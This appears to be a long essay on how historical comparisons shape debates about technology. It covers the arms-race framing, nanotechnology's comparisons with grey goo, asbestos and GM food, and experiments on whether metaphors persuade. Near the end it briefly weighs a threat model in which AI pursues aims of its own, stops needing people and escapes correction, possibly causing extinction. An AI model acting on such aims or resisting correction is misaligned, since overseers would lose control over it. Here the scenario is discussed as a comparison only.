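Holding back is better as long as p is below one half, so a speech that raises the government's estimate of p from 40% to 60% could start a race that neither side wanted. If the government would instead rather win than see both sides hold back, and gives racing alone a score of 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the speech doesn't change the government's choice.

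Some past arms races were partly imaginary. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch the American project, but by 1942 Germany had given up trying to build one for use in the war. The Americans carried on even after Allied investigators discovered this in late 1944. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 intelligence showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, yet by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand.

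Withholding research can alert rivals to its importance. From 1939 Szilard tried to persuade physicists not to publish their findings on fission. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. According to the essay, excessive secrecy after the war also arguably sped up the arms race.

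Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the same essay. By April 1939, four months after the discovery of fission, Germany had held a secret meeting on its military uses, Japan had begun a study of weapons, and British physicists were urging their government to secure uranium from the Belgian Congo. They had all read the published physics and could see that a war was coming, so they did not need anyone to tell them that they were in a race. Soviet leaders later learned about the American bomb from spies, who told them more than any slogan could have.

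People also describe a race in order to argue for stopping it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomes calls for coordination and asks for practical measures. The American officials who drew up plans for international control in 1946 were likewise trying to prevent a nuclear arms race they foresaw.

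These cases do not show how much of the effect came from the words and how much from the rivalry behind them. AI companies would compete for customers and investors even if nobody mentioned China. The phrase is most likely to matter when a government would prefer mutual restraint but doesn't know what its rival is doing. Better information could then have the opposite effect. If an inspection lowered p, the probability that the rival is going ahead, from 60% to 40%, the government would have a reason to hold back.

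## Nanotechnology compared with asbestos and genetically modified food

It is too early to check most comparisons about AI against events, but the debate about nanotechnology began around 2000, and enough has happened since to show how several of its comparisons turned out.

Nanotechnology means studying or manipulating matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The word covers very different things, including ceramic particles in sunscreen, hollow fibres called carbon nanotubes, and as yet unbuilt robots the size of a blood cell. The first official comparisons were hopeful. In 2000, a founding report for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative predicted that the technology could matter at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging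 Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) points out that such comparisons helped to justify new funding.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that molecule-sized machines might one day build almost anything atom by atom. A single gram of carbon contains about 50,000 billion billion atoms, so one machine could never build anything useful by itself. It would first have to make copies of itself, and the copies would have to do the same. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) repeats Drexler's calculation of what would happen if the copying never stopped, an outcome people called "grey goo". If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth.

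In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that researchers should give up technologies as dangerous as nanotechnology. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of tiny robots that hunts people. Prominent chemists were sceptical. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules, said that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". George Whitesides of Harvard said that nobody knew how to make a self-replicating machine of any size.

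A US House of Representatives committee discussed these fears in April 2003. One witness, Ray Kurzweil, thought that self-replicating machines were feasible and dangerous, but he drew reassurance from a comparison with computer viruses. He said people had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers had kept them to a nuisance without any regulation. He expected engineers to answer grey goo with "blue goo", friendly machines that would police the dangerous ones. He considered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that a deadlier threat would provoke a much greater effort.

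That reply overlooks that programmers beat computer viruses by studying each outbreak and then writing a defence. They could try again because they survived every outbreak. Grey goo that doubled every 1,000 seconds would leave defenders less than two days to respond.

### Choosing a comparison

The ETC Group is a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops. In its report, the group asked for a halt to research on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Nanotechnology officials told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the report raised important questions but was flawed and made the wrong recommendations.

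The ETC Group took its comparison with asbestos from Mark Wiesner, an engineer at Rice University in Texas, who had asked whether carbon nanotubes would be "the next asbestos". The group said the comparison was more than rhetoric, because nanotubes, like asbestos fibres, are long and needle-like. Wiesner thought nanotubes posed little threat at the time, since they tended to clump together, but other researchers were looking for ways to separate them. Industry advocates cited a Polish experiment in which guinea pigs' lungs seemed normal four weeks after researchers put nanotubes into their windpipes. The ETC Group replied that tobacco smoke would pass the same test. The reply was fair, because asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer in people.

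Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, testified at the same hearing as Kurzweil. She told the committee that *Prey* was fiction but that the fear it spread could ruin her industry. She said that new technologies begin with a high "wow index", but that mishandled concerns can turn "wow" into "yuck" and then into bankruptcy, and she gave GM food as an example. Her model was the Human Genome Project, which had spent up to 5% of its budget on studying ethical and social questions. She asked Congress to do the same for nanotechnology.

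Colvin also mentioned asbestos and the insecticide DDT, which had harmed people or wildlife before anyone examined them properly. These examples illustrate the risk that nanotechnology products might be unsafe, while GM food illustrates the risk that people might reject safe ones. Public discussion might help with rejection, but only toxicologists could do much about unsafe products.

The historian McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, finds that Colvin's story about GM food gets both the beginning and the end wrong. Critics attacked genetic engineering from the beginning, so there was never a period of pure "wow", and the big agricultural companies prospered after the protests instead of going bankrupt. He adds that people were almost certain to object to living organisms that companies designed as food and released into the countryside. Much of nanotechnology, by contrast,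 does not involve living things.

European officials regarded the revolt against GM food as a political failure and wanted to stop nanotechnology from becoming "the next GM". According to Schwarz-Plaschg, fear of a repeat helped to create many programmes in which members of the public discussed nanotechnology, along with research into its social effects.

McCray argues that how people defined nanotechnology largely determined which comparison they used. Those who thought of it as a new material compared it to asbestos and wanted safety tests. Those who thought of it as an invisible threat to the planet could compare it to radioactive fallout, and at the 2003 hearing Congressman David Wu brought up the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A third group, who saw it as a set of laboratory techniques, took gene splicing as their precedent, which scientists had voluntarily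 paused in the 1970s until the US government issued guidelines. Those guidelines applied only to federally funded research, so similar ones would have missed much of the nanotechnology industry.

McCray concludes that no single comparison fits all of nanotechnology, partly because the term is too broad. People could find out whether a particular kind of nanotube resembles asbestos, but not whether nanotechnology as a whole does.

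### Eleven comparisons about food

In *Nano is like* (2014), Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg, then publishing as Claudia Schwarz, studied how ordinary Austrians used such comparisons. She analysed transcripts of four discussion groups, on medicine, information technology, food and consumer products, from a University of Vienna project that ran from 2008 to 2012. Participants chose from cards describing possible applications and then discussed them. Schwarz examined the function of each comparison in the conversation, such as supporting a claim or ending a topic. She did not try to measure participants' private opinions.

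She lists eleven main comparisons from the food group. Participants mentioned nuclear energy because experts had contradicted one another about it, and X-rays because people had been excited about them before learning that they were harmful. They also mentioned asbestos, medicines, mobile phones and "functional" foods with added health benefits. The other five comparisons were with GM food, and each made a different point.

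| What participants recalled about GM food | What they concluded about nanofood |
|---|---|
| sellers told people it was good for them | such promises would be no more acceptable now |
| producers gained from it | only producers would benefit |
| labels put buyers off | nanofood with similar labels would not sell |
| the labelling rules had flaws | similar rules would be meaningless |
| the public rejected it | the public might reject nanofood too |

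Two of these conclusions are hard to reconcile, because a label that stops people from buying a product is not meaningless. Schwarz-Plaschg thinks such inconsistencies reflect a complicated subject, and that a group that tries out several conflicting comparisons shows more imagination than one that settles on a single comparison. Her view is reasonable for a discussion, but an official writing the labelling rules can't accept both conclusions and would need evidence about what shoppers do.

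Officials and participants also drew different lessons from the history of GM food. Officials saw the protests as a disaster to avoid, while members of the public tended to see them as a success because citizens had stopped powerful companies and governments from imposing a product on them. The two groups agreed about what happened, so studying the history more closely would not have settled which lesson to draw.

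### A Nazi comparison

In the medicine group, one card described tiny robots that might repair damaged DNA and stop ageing. A man Schwarz calls Bruno said this would be a great breakthrough. Another participant asked, "To where?" A woman Schwarz calls Eva asked who would define a perfect human being. When Bruno called DNA repair humanity's biggest goal, Eva replied that the Nazis' biggest goal had been to exterminate disabled people. Bruno tried to object, but others talked over him, and he moved on to another card.

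Schwarz says that Eva used the comparison to warn of a new eugenics and to tell Bruno that he could not simply report what scientists wanted without taking a moral position. It did not start a quarrel, Schwarz suggests, because Eva had not likened Bruno himself to a Nazi. *A Nazi analogy in action*, her abstract about the same exchange, cites it as an example of how a comparison can frame or even end a debate.

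Eva's best point was her question about who would define perfection, which is worth asking about any plan to improve people, but the Nazi comparison did not help answer it. Nazi doctors killed people who had no choice, whereas the card described a treatment that patients might want, so Eva still needed to explain how one could lead to the other. Bruno later cited the poison gas of the Holocaust as proof that people can misuse any technology, which implied that the technology was not to blame.

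A much milder comparison had more effect on Bruno, who was enthusiastic about a "laboratory on a chip" that would diagnose illnesses on the spot. A participant called Franz suggested it might turn out like the Austrian railways' ticket machines. Everyone laughed, and Bruno admitted he had been imagining a chip that never went wrong. He may have had personal reasons for his optimism, since he had a nano-coated stent in a heart artery.

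### What makes a comparison persuasive

Schwarz-Plaschg thinks comparisons both open and restrict the imagination. They connect an unfamiliar technology with real events, which keeps a discussion from drifting into science fiction, but they also make some questions seem central and others irrelevant. For example, the comparison with asbestos drew attention to measurable health risks and away from questions such as who would profit from nanotechnology and whether anyone needed it.

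In her view, the speaker's standing helps explain which comparisons people accept, because they have to decide whose comparisons to trust, whereas logic does not explain it. She also points to the power of "the shared", meaning that a comparison works best when everyone present knows the source and already agrees about what it means. Franz's joke about ticket machines would have meant little to anyone who had never used one. Asbestos is familiar in many countries, but other sources are national. Austrians in her groups could refer to Zwentendorf, a nuclear power station that their country built and then voted in 1978 never to switch on.

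She also describes a 2012 panel discussion in Vienna, where speakers' comparisons suited their roles. A consumer advocate pointed out that doctors had noticed lung disease from asbestos around 1900, but the law did not ban asbestos until 1990. A student mentioned thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. An industry representative said that nanotechnology was nothing new, since food had contained it since the 1960s. A politician welcomed the thalidomide example because it let him say how much regulators had learned. He added that he could not promise such a disaster would never happen again.

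These transcripts are good evidence of how people argue with comparisons but weaker evidence of what persuades them, since Bruno may have left as optimistic as he arrived. Researchers could learn more about what persuades people by giving different comparisons to randomly chosen groups. Schwarz-Plaschg is right that a comparison can win acceptance without being sound, but some comparisons are both persuasive and sound. People found the asbestos comparison persuasive because they had all heard of asbestos, and toxicologists could test whether the comparison was sound.

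### Asbestos in the laboratory

By 2003 toxicologists knew a good deal about why asbestos is dangerous. *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* describes the rule they use. A harmful fibre is thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung, too long for the lung's cleaning cells (macrophages) to swallow, and durable enough not to dissolve or break. A macrophage that has only half swallowed a fibre keeps releasing substances that cause inflammation, which can lead to scarring and cancer over many years.

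*Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) applies this rule to the pleura, the membrane that lines the chest and covers the lungs. A small fraction of inhaled particles reaches the pleura and normally drains away through tiny pores. Long fibres cannot get through the pores, so they collect there and cause inflammation, which may eventually lead to mesothelioma, the cancer of the pleura that asbestos is notorious for causing.

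This mechanism gave the comparison the vertical relation it needed, a causal link between the shape of asbestos fibres and the disease they cause. People had previously argued about whether nanotubes looked enough like asbestos. Now the comparison led to a testable prediction that long nanotubes would behave like asbestos and short ones would not.

Research groups led by Takagi, Poland, Sakamoto and Muller published the first important animal experiments in 2008 and 2009. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* compares them. All four groups used multiwalled nanotubes, which consist of several nested tubes.

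| Group | Animals | Dose per animal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | mice bred to be prone to cancer | 3 mg | mesothelioma |
| Poland | ordinary mice | 0.05 mg | inflammation and scar-like lumps within a week from long tubes, but not from short ones |
| Sakamoto | rats | 0.24 mg | mesothelioma within 40 weeks |
| Muller | rats | 2 to 20 mg | no mesothelioma after two years |

Takagi's experiment drew criticism because the dose was very high and the mice lacked one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Poland's group used ordinary mice and a sixtieth of the dose, but did not wait to see whether the inflammation would turn into cancer. Muller's result is reassuring because some of the rats received more than eighty times Sakamoto's dose, but it may not apply to longer nanotubes. Muller's tubes were less than a thousandth of a millimetre long, and the rule for asbestos predicts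 that such short tubes would do little harm.

According to later estimates in *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, fibres longer than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) get stuck in the pleura, and macrophages cannot fully swallow those longer than about 10. Durability also matters. When researchers soaked four kinds of nanotube in a fluid resembling that of the lung, one kind lost about 30% of its mass and broke into shorter pieces, and it then caused less inflammation in mice.

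The main weakness of the early experiments is that researchers injected the nanotubes into animals, mostly into the abdomen, which has a lining like that of the chest. This shows what nanotubes do once they reach the lining, but not how many would reach it if a worker breathed them in. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that inhaled one type of long nanotube, MWCNT-7, for two years developed more lung cancers than usual but no mesothelioma. The comparison with asbestos therefore held for lung cancer, which asbestos also causes, but not for mesothelioma, the disease that had prompted the comparison. *The mechanism of pleural inflammation by long carbon nanotubes* adds that nobody knows exactly how fibres of any kind cause mesothelioma.

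### From experiments to rules

In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air. The following year the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one multiwalled nanotube, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found the evidence on other nanotubes too weak to classify them. The European Union has since classified a group of multiwalled tubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. Its definition covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long and at least 30 nanometres thick, so the law now distinguishes nanotubes by the features that make asbestos dangerous.

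Some campaigners wanted a broader rule. In 2019 ChemSec, a Swedish environmental group, put all carbon nanotubes on its list of chemicals that companies should replace. Steffen Foss Hansen, who had counted false alarms with Joel Tickner, defended the decision. Other scientists objected that banning every kind would be unjustified, because nanotubes vary so much in length, stiffness and durability. The experiments support the critics, at least on mesothelioma. But a buyer may not know which kind of tube a product contains, which is a practical argument for listing them all.

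Researchers have not yet linked any human case of mesothelioma to nanotubes. This is only slightly reassuring, because the disease typically appears thirty or forty years after people breathe in asbestos, and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000. Manufacturers now use nanotubes in large quantities, especially in batteries, where they are sealed in. People who handle the loose powder are most at risk.

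### What became of grey goo

Interest in grey goo faded quickly. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. They thought somebody might build such a machine on purpose, but not by accident. After newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo, he wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the danger. Instead, he repeated someone else's comparison of nanotechnology with thalidomide. That July the ETC Group reported in *Nanotech* (2004) that governments in Europe and North America were openly discussing the health risks of nanoscale materials, which they had not done a year earlier.

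Kurzweil's forecasts for specific dates have done badly. He told Congress in 2003 that by 2010 people's glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto their retinas. He also said that people would need to start building defences against dangerous nanobots in the late 2010s, but no such nanobots existed then.

Toxicologists could inject mice with nanotubes in 2008, but nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind, so its danger remains untested. Drexler's best evidence that one is possible was the living cell, which builds copies of itself from molecules. He calculated that the descendants of a bacterium dividing every twenty minutes would outweigh the Earth within two days, but in more than three billion years bacteria have always run out of food or room first. An engineered machine might escape some of those limits, but its designer would have to explain how.

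### The revolt that did not come

The public also did not turn against nanotechnology as it had against GM food in Europe. Schwarz-Plaschg observed that by 2018 comparisons had become less central to the debate, perhaps because nanotechnology was by then established.

It is hard to tell whether the warnings of a revolt were mistaken or whether people acted on them in time. The nanotechnology law that Congress passed in November 2003 did much of what Colvin had asked for, calling for public discussion and research on social effects. European governments paid for similar work. But these discussions reached only a tiny share of the public, so they probably do not explain why most people stayed calm. The differences that McCray lists seem a better explanation. Most people encountered nanotechnology, if they noticed it at all, in products such as sunscreen and tennis racquets.

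The French government's national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010 provoked the kind of protest that officials had hoped to prevent. Demonstrators who believed that the important decisions had already been made shouted down speakers, and the organisers had to cancel several meetings.

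## How comparisons change public opinion

Unlike Schwarz-Plaschg's discussion groups, randomised experiments can show whether a comparison changes anyone's opinion. Everyone gets the same information and questions, and only the comparison differs between groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the comparison is the likely cause.

A comparison might change what people believe about a technology, how they feel about it, or what they want a government to do, and one of these can change without the others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, therefore has separate questions on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation. Someone could see AI as mostly an opportunity and still want strict rules for it, as many people do with cars.

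### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions included the same statistics, which showed murders rising from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime.

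Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it and then kill or cage it. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students reasoned about crime in a similar way. Of those who read that crime was a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of those who read that it was a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most students cited the crime statistics instead.

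Four more experiments with online volunteers varied where the metaphor appeared. In the last two, participants chose which of four issues to investigate instead of proposing a solution. The figures are the percentages who favoured enforcement.

| Where the metaphor appeared | Task | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| throughout the report | propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| one word in the first sentence | propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
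| nowhere, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| one word in the first sentence | choose an issue | 40% | 22% |
| one word in the last sentence | choose an issue | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about the word had no effect, and neither did a metaphor that came after the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor gives readers a framework for interpreting what follows. For example, the report said the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which could mean different things depending on whether the city faced a beast or a virus. If they are right, a comparison with the atomic bomb would have more effect at the beginning of an article about AI than at the end.

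*Metaphors We Think With* estimates that the metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by 8. But 8 points is a small gap between parties, and the estimates for the metaphors are imprecise. The second experiment compared about 250 people, so the true difference between its two metaphor groups, measured at 71% and 54%, could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29 points. None of the experiments included a group that read the same report with a neutral word, so it is also hard to tell how much each metaphor contributed.

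### Crime as a problem

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added a group that read "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions of the report without the other phrases that could suit a beast or a virus, such as the remark that Addison had to "regain its strength". In their first two experiments, people ranked five policies before and after reading the report.

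The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of four experiments. The first took place in the Netherlands, with the real city of Almere in place of Addison, and the others in the United States. With about 250 participants, each of the first three had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person from 0, for ranking two reforms highest, to 2, for ranking two enforcement policies highest. The average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, so support for enforcement was, if anything, slightly lower with the beast.

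Reading about crime at all did seem to matter. In the second experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people read. Part of this rise may have been a sensible response to the question, because the first ranking was about large American cities in general and the second was about a city where crime was soaring. Similarly, if people become more worried about AI after reading an article that compares it to the bomb, the cause may be the rest of the article. To measure the effect of the comparison itself, a study needs another group that reads the same article without it.

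In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported three preliminary surveys and two new experiments. They found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier studies, but the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They argued that researchers need up-to-date measures of what people already think. This is reasonable, since a metaphor can't persuade people of something nearly all of them already believe. Still, an effect that appears in one team's experiments but not in another team's larger experiment is too unreliable to use for predicting how people will respond to a comparison about AI.

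### Averages over many experiments

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis*, by Sopory and Dillard, combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.07 between the use of metaphor instead of literal language and attitude change. A later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09. Squaring these figures shows that the choice between metaphorical and literal language accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's responses.

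*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments on political messages, with 34,783 participants. It included only studies with a non-metaphorical version of the message, so it left out the 2011 crime experiments but included the four by Steen and colleagues. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which would raise agreement from 50% to about 54% on an evenly split question. The last column of the table converts the paper's other results in the same way.

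| | Effect in standard deviations | Agreement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| all metaphorical messages | 0.11 | 54% |
| metaphor in a few words | 0.04 | 52% |
| metaphor as the message's organising idea | 0.22 | 59% |
| effect on beliefs | 0.29 | 61% |
| effect on attitudes, including policy preferences | 0.10 | 54% |

Metaphors changed what people believed more than what they wanted done. Ten of the studies asked what people intended to do, such as whether they would vote, and together they showed no reliable effect.

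The gap between the second and third rows matters because comparisons about AI often run for several paragraphs. An experiment on words might describe politics with terms like "battle" and "attack", while an experiment on organising ideas might use a news report that treats a whole election as a military campaign, even if it contains no military words. Historical comparisons are usually more like the election report, so 0.22 may be the better guide to their effect. But Brugman and colleagues defined this category broadly, counting news about political conflict as metaphorical because "conflict" can also mean a physical fight. Reports that emphasise conflict usually differ from other reports in content as well, which may explain some of the measured effect.

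The average may also overstate the effect, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Experiments in journals had an average effect of 0.13, and those in dissertations and elsewhere averaged 0.05, although that difference could be due to chance. Metaphors used as organising ideas had about half as much effect when the topic was science or education, including climate change, as they did for other topics. If the same is true for AI, the effect of such a comparison might be closer to 0.11 than to 0.22.

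### Twelve thousand descriptions of AI

Many claims about the language of AI come from studying texts rather than readers. For example, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that the word "hallucination" makes a program's errors sound like the experiences of a mind, while its technical definition lets researchers deny that they meant this. The paper says such terms influence the public and policymakers. That is plausible, but analyzing the terms cannot show how many readers they mislead.

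In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to think of a metaphor for how AI works and complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, matching the population by gender, ethnicity, education and age. After they removed unusable answers, including some that resembled ChatGPT's, about 11,800 metaphors remained.

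Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20. The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), and to a brain (10%). Search engines followed at 9%, then assistants and robots at 8% each. Only about 1% of answers were comparisons to a god, and 0.5% were comparisons to a thief.

Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. To measure this, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", as in "He is a teacher". They also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of words related to each trait. The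 average warmth score rose by 41%, and the average competence score fell by 8%.

The figure for warmth needs caution because the scale runs from −1 to 1, so if the average starts near zero, even a slight rise is a large percentage. The software also misjudged some answers, rating "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of answers. The shift in comparisons from computers to friends and teachers is easier to trust because it comes from what people actually wrote.

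People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less than others did, and those who called it a brain or a god tended to trust it more. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey month and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained 6% more. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 10%, 2% and 5%.

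The link between the metaphors people choose for AI and their trust in it is a correlation, which could arise in several ways. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, but an illustrator who has lost work to AI might already distrust it and choose the word for that reason. People also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so someone who had just written "thief" may have wanted to sound consistent. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether metaphors affect behaviour.

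None of the 20 groups consists of comparisons with nuclear weapons, eugenics or failed alarms. The question was about how AI works, not how dangerous it is, so their absence does not show that the public rejects such comparisons. One person compared AI to a ghost, saying that it can help but "might not be inherently good". The psychologist in Quillette instead compared the fear of AI to the fear of ghosts.

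### Extinction and nearer harms

Gebru, Torres and other critics worry that talk of superhuman machines distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

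Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. The experiments had so many participants that they would probably have detected any large drop in concern about immediate harms. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, says the study was the first to provide systematic data showing that people remain aware of present harms after apocalyptic warnings.

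The result applies to individual readers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that it does not show whether talk of existential risk affects funding and political agendas. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but grant money and parliamentary time used for one are not available for the other. To test for this distraction, researchers would have to study budgets and legislation.

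*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. It recommends that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and reports that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this approach.

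Psychological barriers are only one possible explanation for why people respond more to warnings about job losses than to warnings about extinction. People may instead think job losses are more likely. If so, campaigners who assumed that people were avoiding the thought of death would misjudge their audience.

Both studies compared different kinds of harm, so they show which dangers concern people, but not whether it helps to compare a danger to the bomb.

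### Comparisons with history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it does not measure how the public responds to it. A 1981 study by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gives some idea of what a historical comparison can do. Stanford students advised the United States on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small country. Some read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars. In another version, the refugees fled in small boats, as they had after the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended stronger intervention, although the refugees' means of transport had no bearing on what the United States should do. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War than the other students did.

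The experiment suggests that a historical comparison can influence policy advice even when nobody states it. But the students were advising on an invented crisis they had no prior opinion about. Many people already have opinions about AI, and more than a billion use it, so what they know from experience may weaken the effect of a reminder of Hiroshima.

None of these experiments tested comparisons with eugenics or belief in ghosts, so their persuasive effect is unknown. Either comparison could backfire. Someone who worries about AI may feel insulted to hear that the worry is like a belief in ghosts, and stop listening. A couple who have used embryo selection may react the same way to the word "eugenics". But an undecided listener might find either comparison convincing.

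Most of these experiments also measure opinion a few minutes after people read a single message. This could underestimate the effect of a comparison that people hear for years from film-makers, politicians and scientists, or overestimate it, because people outside a laboratory may read only part of an article and soon forget it. Brugman and colleagues combined 91 studies, but their analysis does not settle this, because they used only the first message or the first measurement from any study that had several. None of those studies measured political behaviour, and a voter who tells a survey that AI needs strict regulation may still choose a candidate because of another issue, such as food prices.

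In public debate, people usually hear more than one comparison, and few of the experiments allow for that. In the first experiment of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), people saw crime described as a beast and as a virus, side by side. They could work out that the beast suggested enforcement and the virus suggested reform, but the experiment did not test which would persuade them. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that equally strong opposing arguments tended to cancel out when people heard both. If comparisons work the same way, someone who hears a technology compared to both the bomb and the coffee houses may end up with roughly the opinion they started with.

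Researchers could test this by giving four groups the same facts about AI. One group would also read the comparison with the bomb, another the comparison with coffee, and a third both. The fourth would read only the facts. All four would answer separate questions about the danger, their feelings and the policies they want, then answer them again a month later. If the effect is about 0.11 standard deviations, each group would need roughly 1,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The second crime experiment had about 125 people in each group.

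## Why experts choose different comparisons

Most persuasion experiments test people who have thought little about the subject. Experts on AI have usually made up their minds already, and they often accept the same facts but prefer different comparisons. In late 2026, AI agents can often do a day's programming and more than a billion people use AI, but it still runs in data centres that people build, power and repair. Someone could reason from these facts by analogy with electricity, industrial machinery, or the animals that died out as humans spread.

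| AI compared with | What to expect | Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| electricity | large benefits over several decades | people decide how to use AI, and reorganising work sets the pace | AI reorganises companies within a year or two |
| industrial machinery | more wealth, but lasting losses for some skilled workers | people stay better than machines at some valuable work | AI takes the new jobs as well as the old ones |
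| humans displacing other species | loss of control, perhaps extinction | AI pursues aims of its own and stops needing people | far more capable AI still accepts correction |

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity grew quickly only in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. If AI follows the same course, its effects will take decades, and safety rules will control its dangers as they control faulty wiring. AI's billion users are consistent with this, because many factories had electric light long before they rearranged their machines. The comparison may not hold, though, because an AI agent might be able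 to plan a new factory, which electricity could not do.

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, when employers were using it to cut wages and hire untrained people. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites had good reason to worry, though their name now usually means someone with an irrational fear of progress. Handloom weavers' wages fell by more than half between 1805 and the 1820s, and British wages overall lagged behind output until about 1840. Someone who reasons from this history expects AI to make society richer while ruining some trades for a generation. That expectation would be wrong if displaced workers soon found equally good jobs, or if wages fell in nearly every occupation while output grew.

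### Mammoths and horses

People who compare AI with a new species point out that many large mammals disappeared after humans reached their continents. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023) that intelligence doesn't decide such cases. Their example is the spread of land plants hundreds of millions of years ago, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI is doing none of these. People supply AI's electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humans alive.

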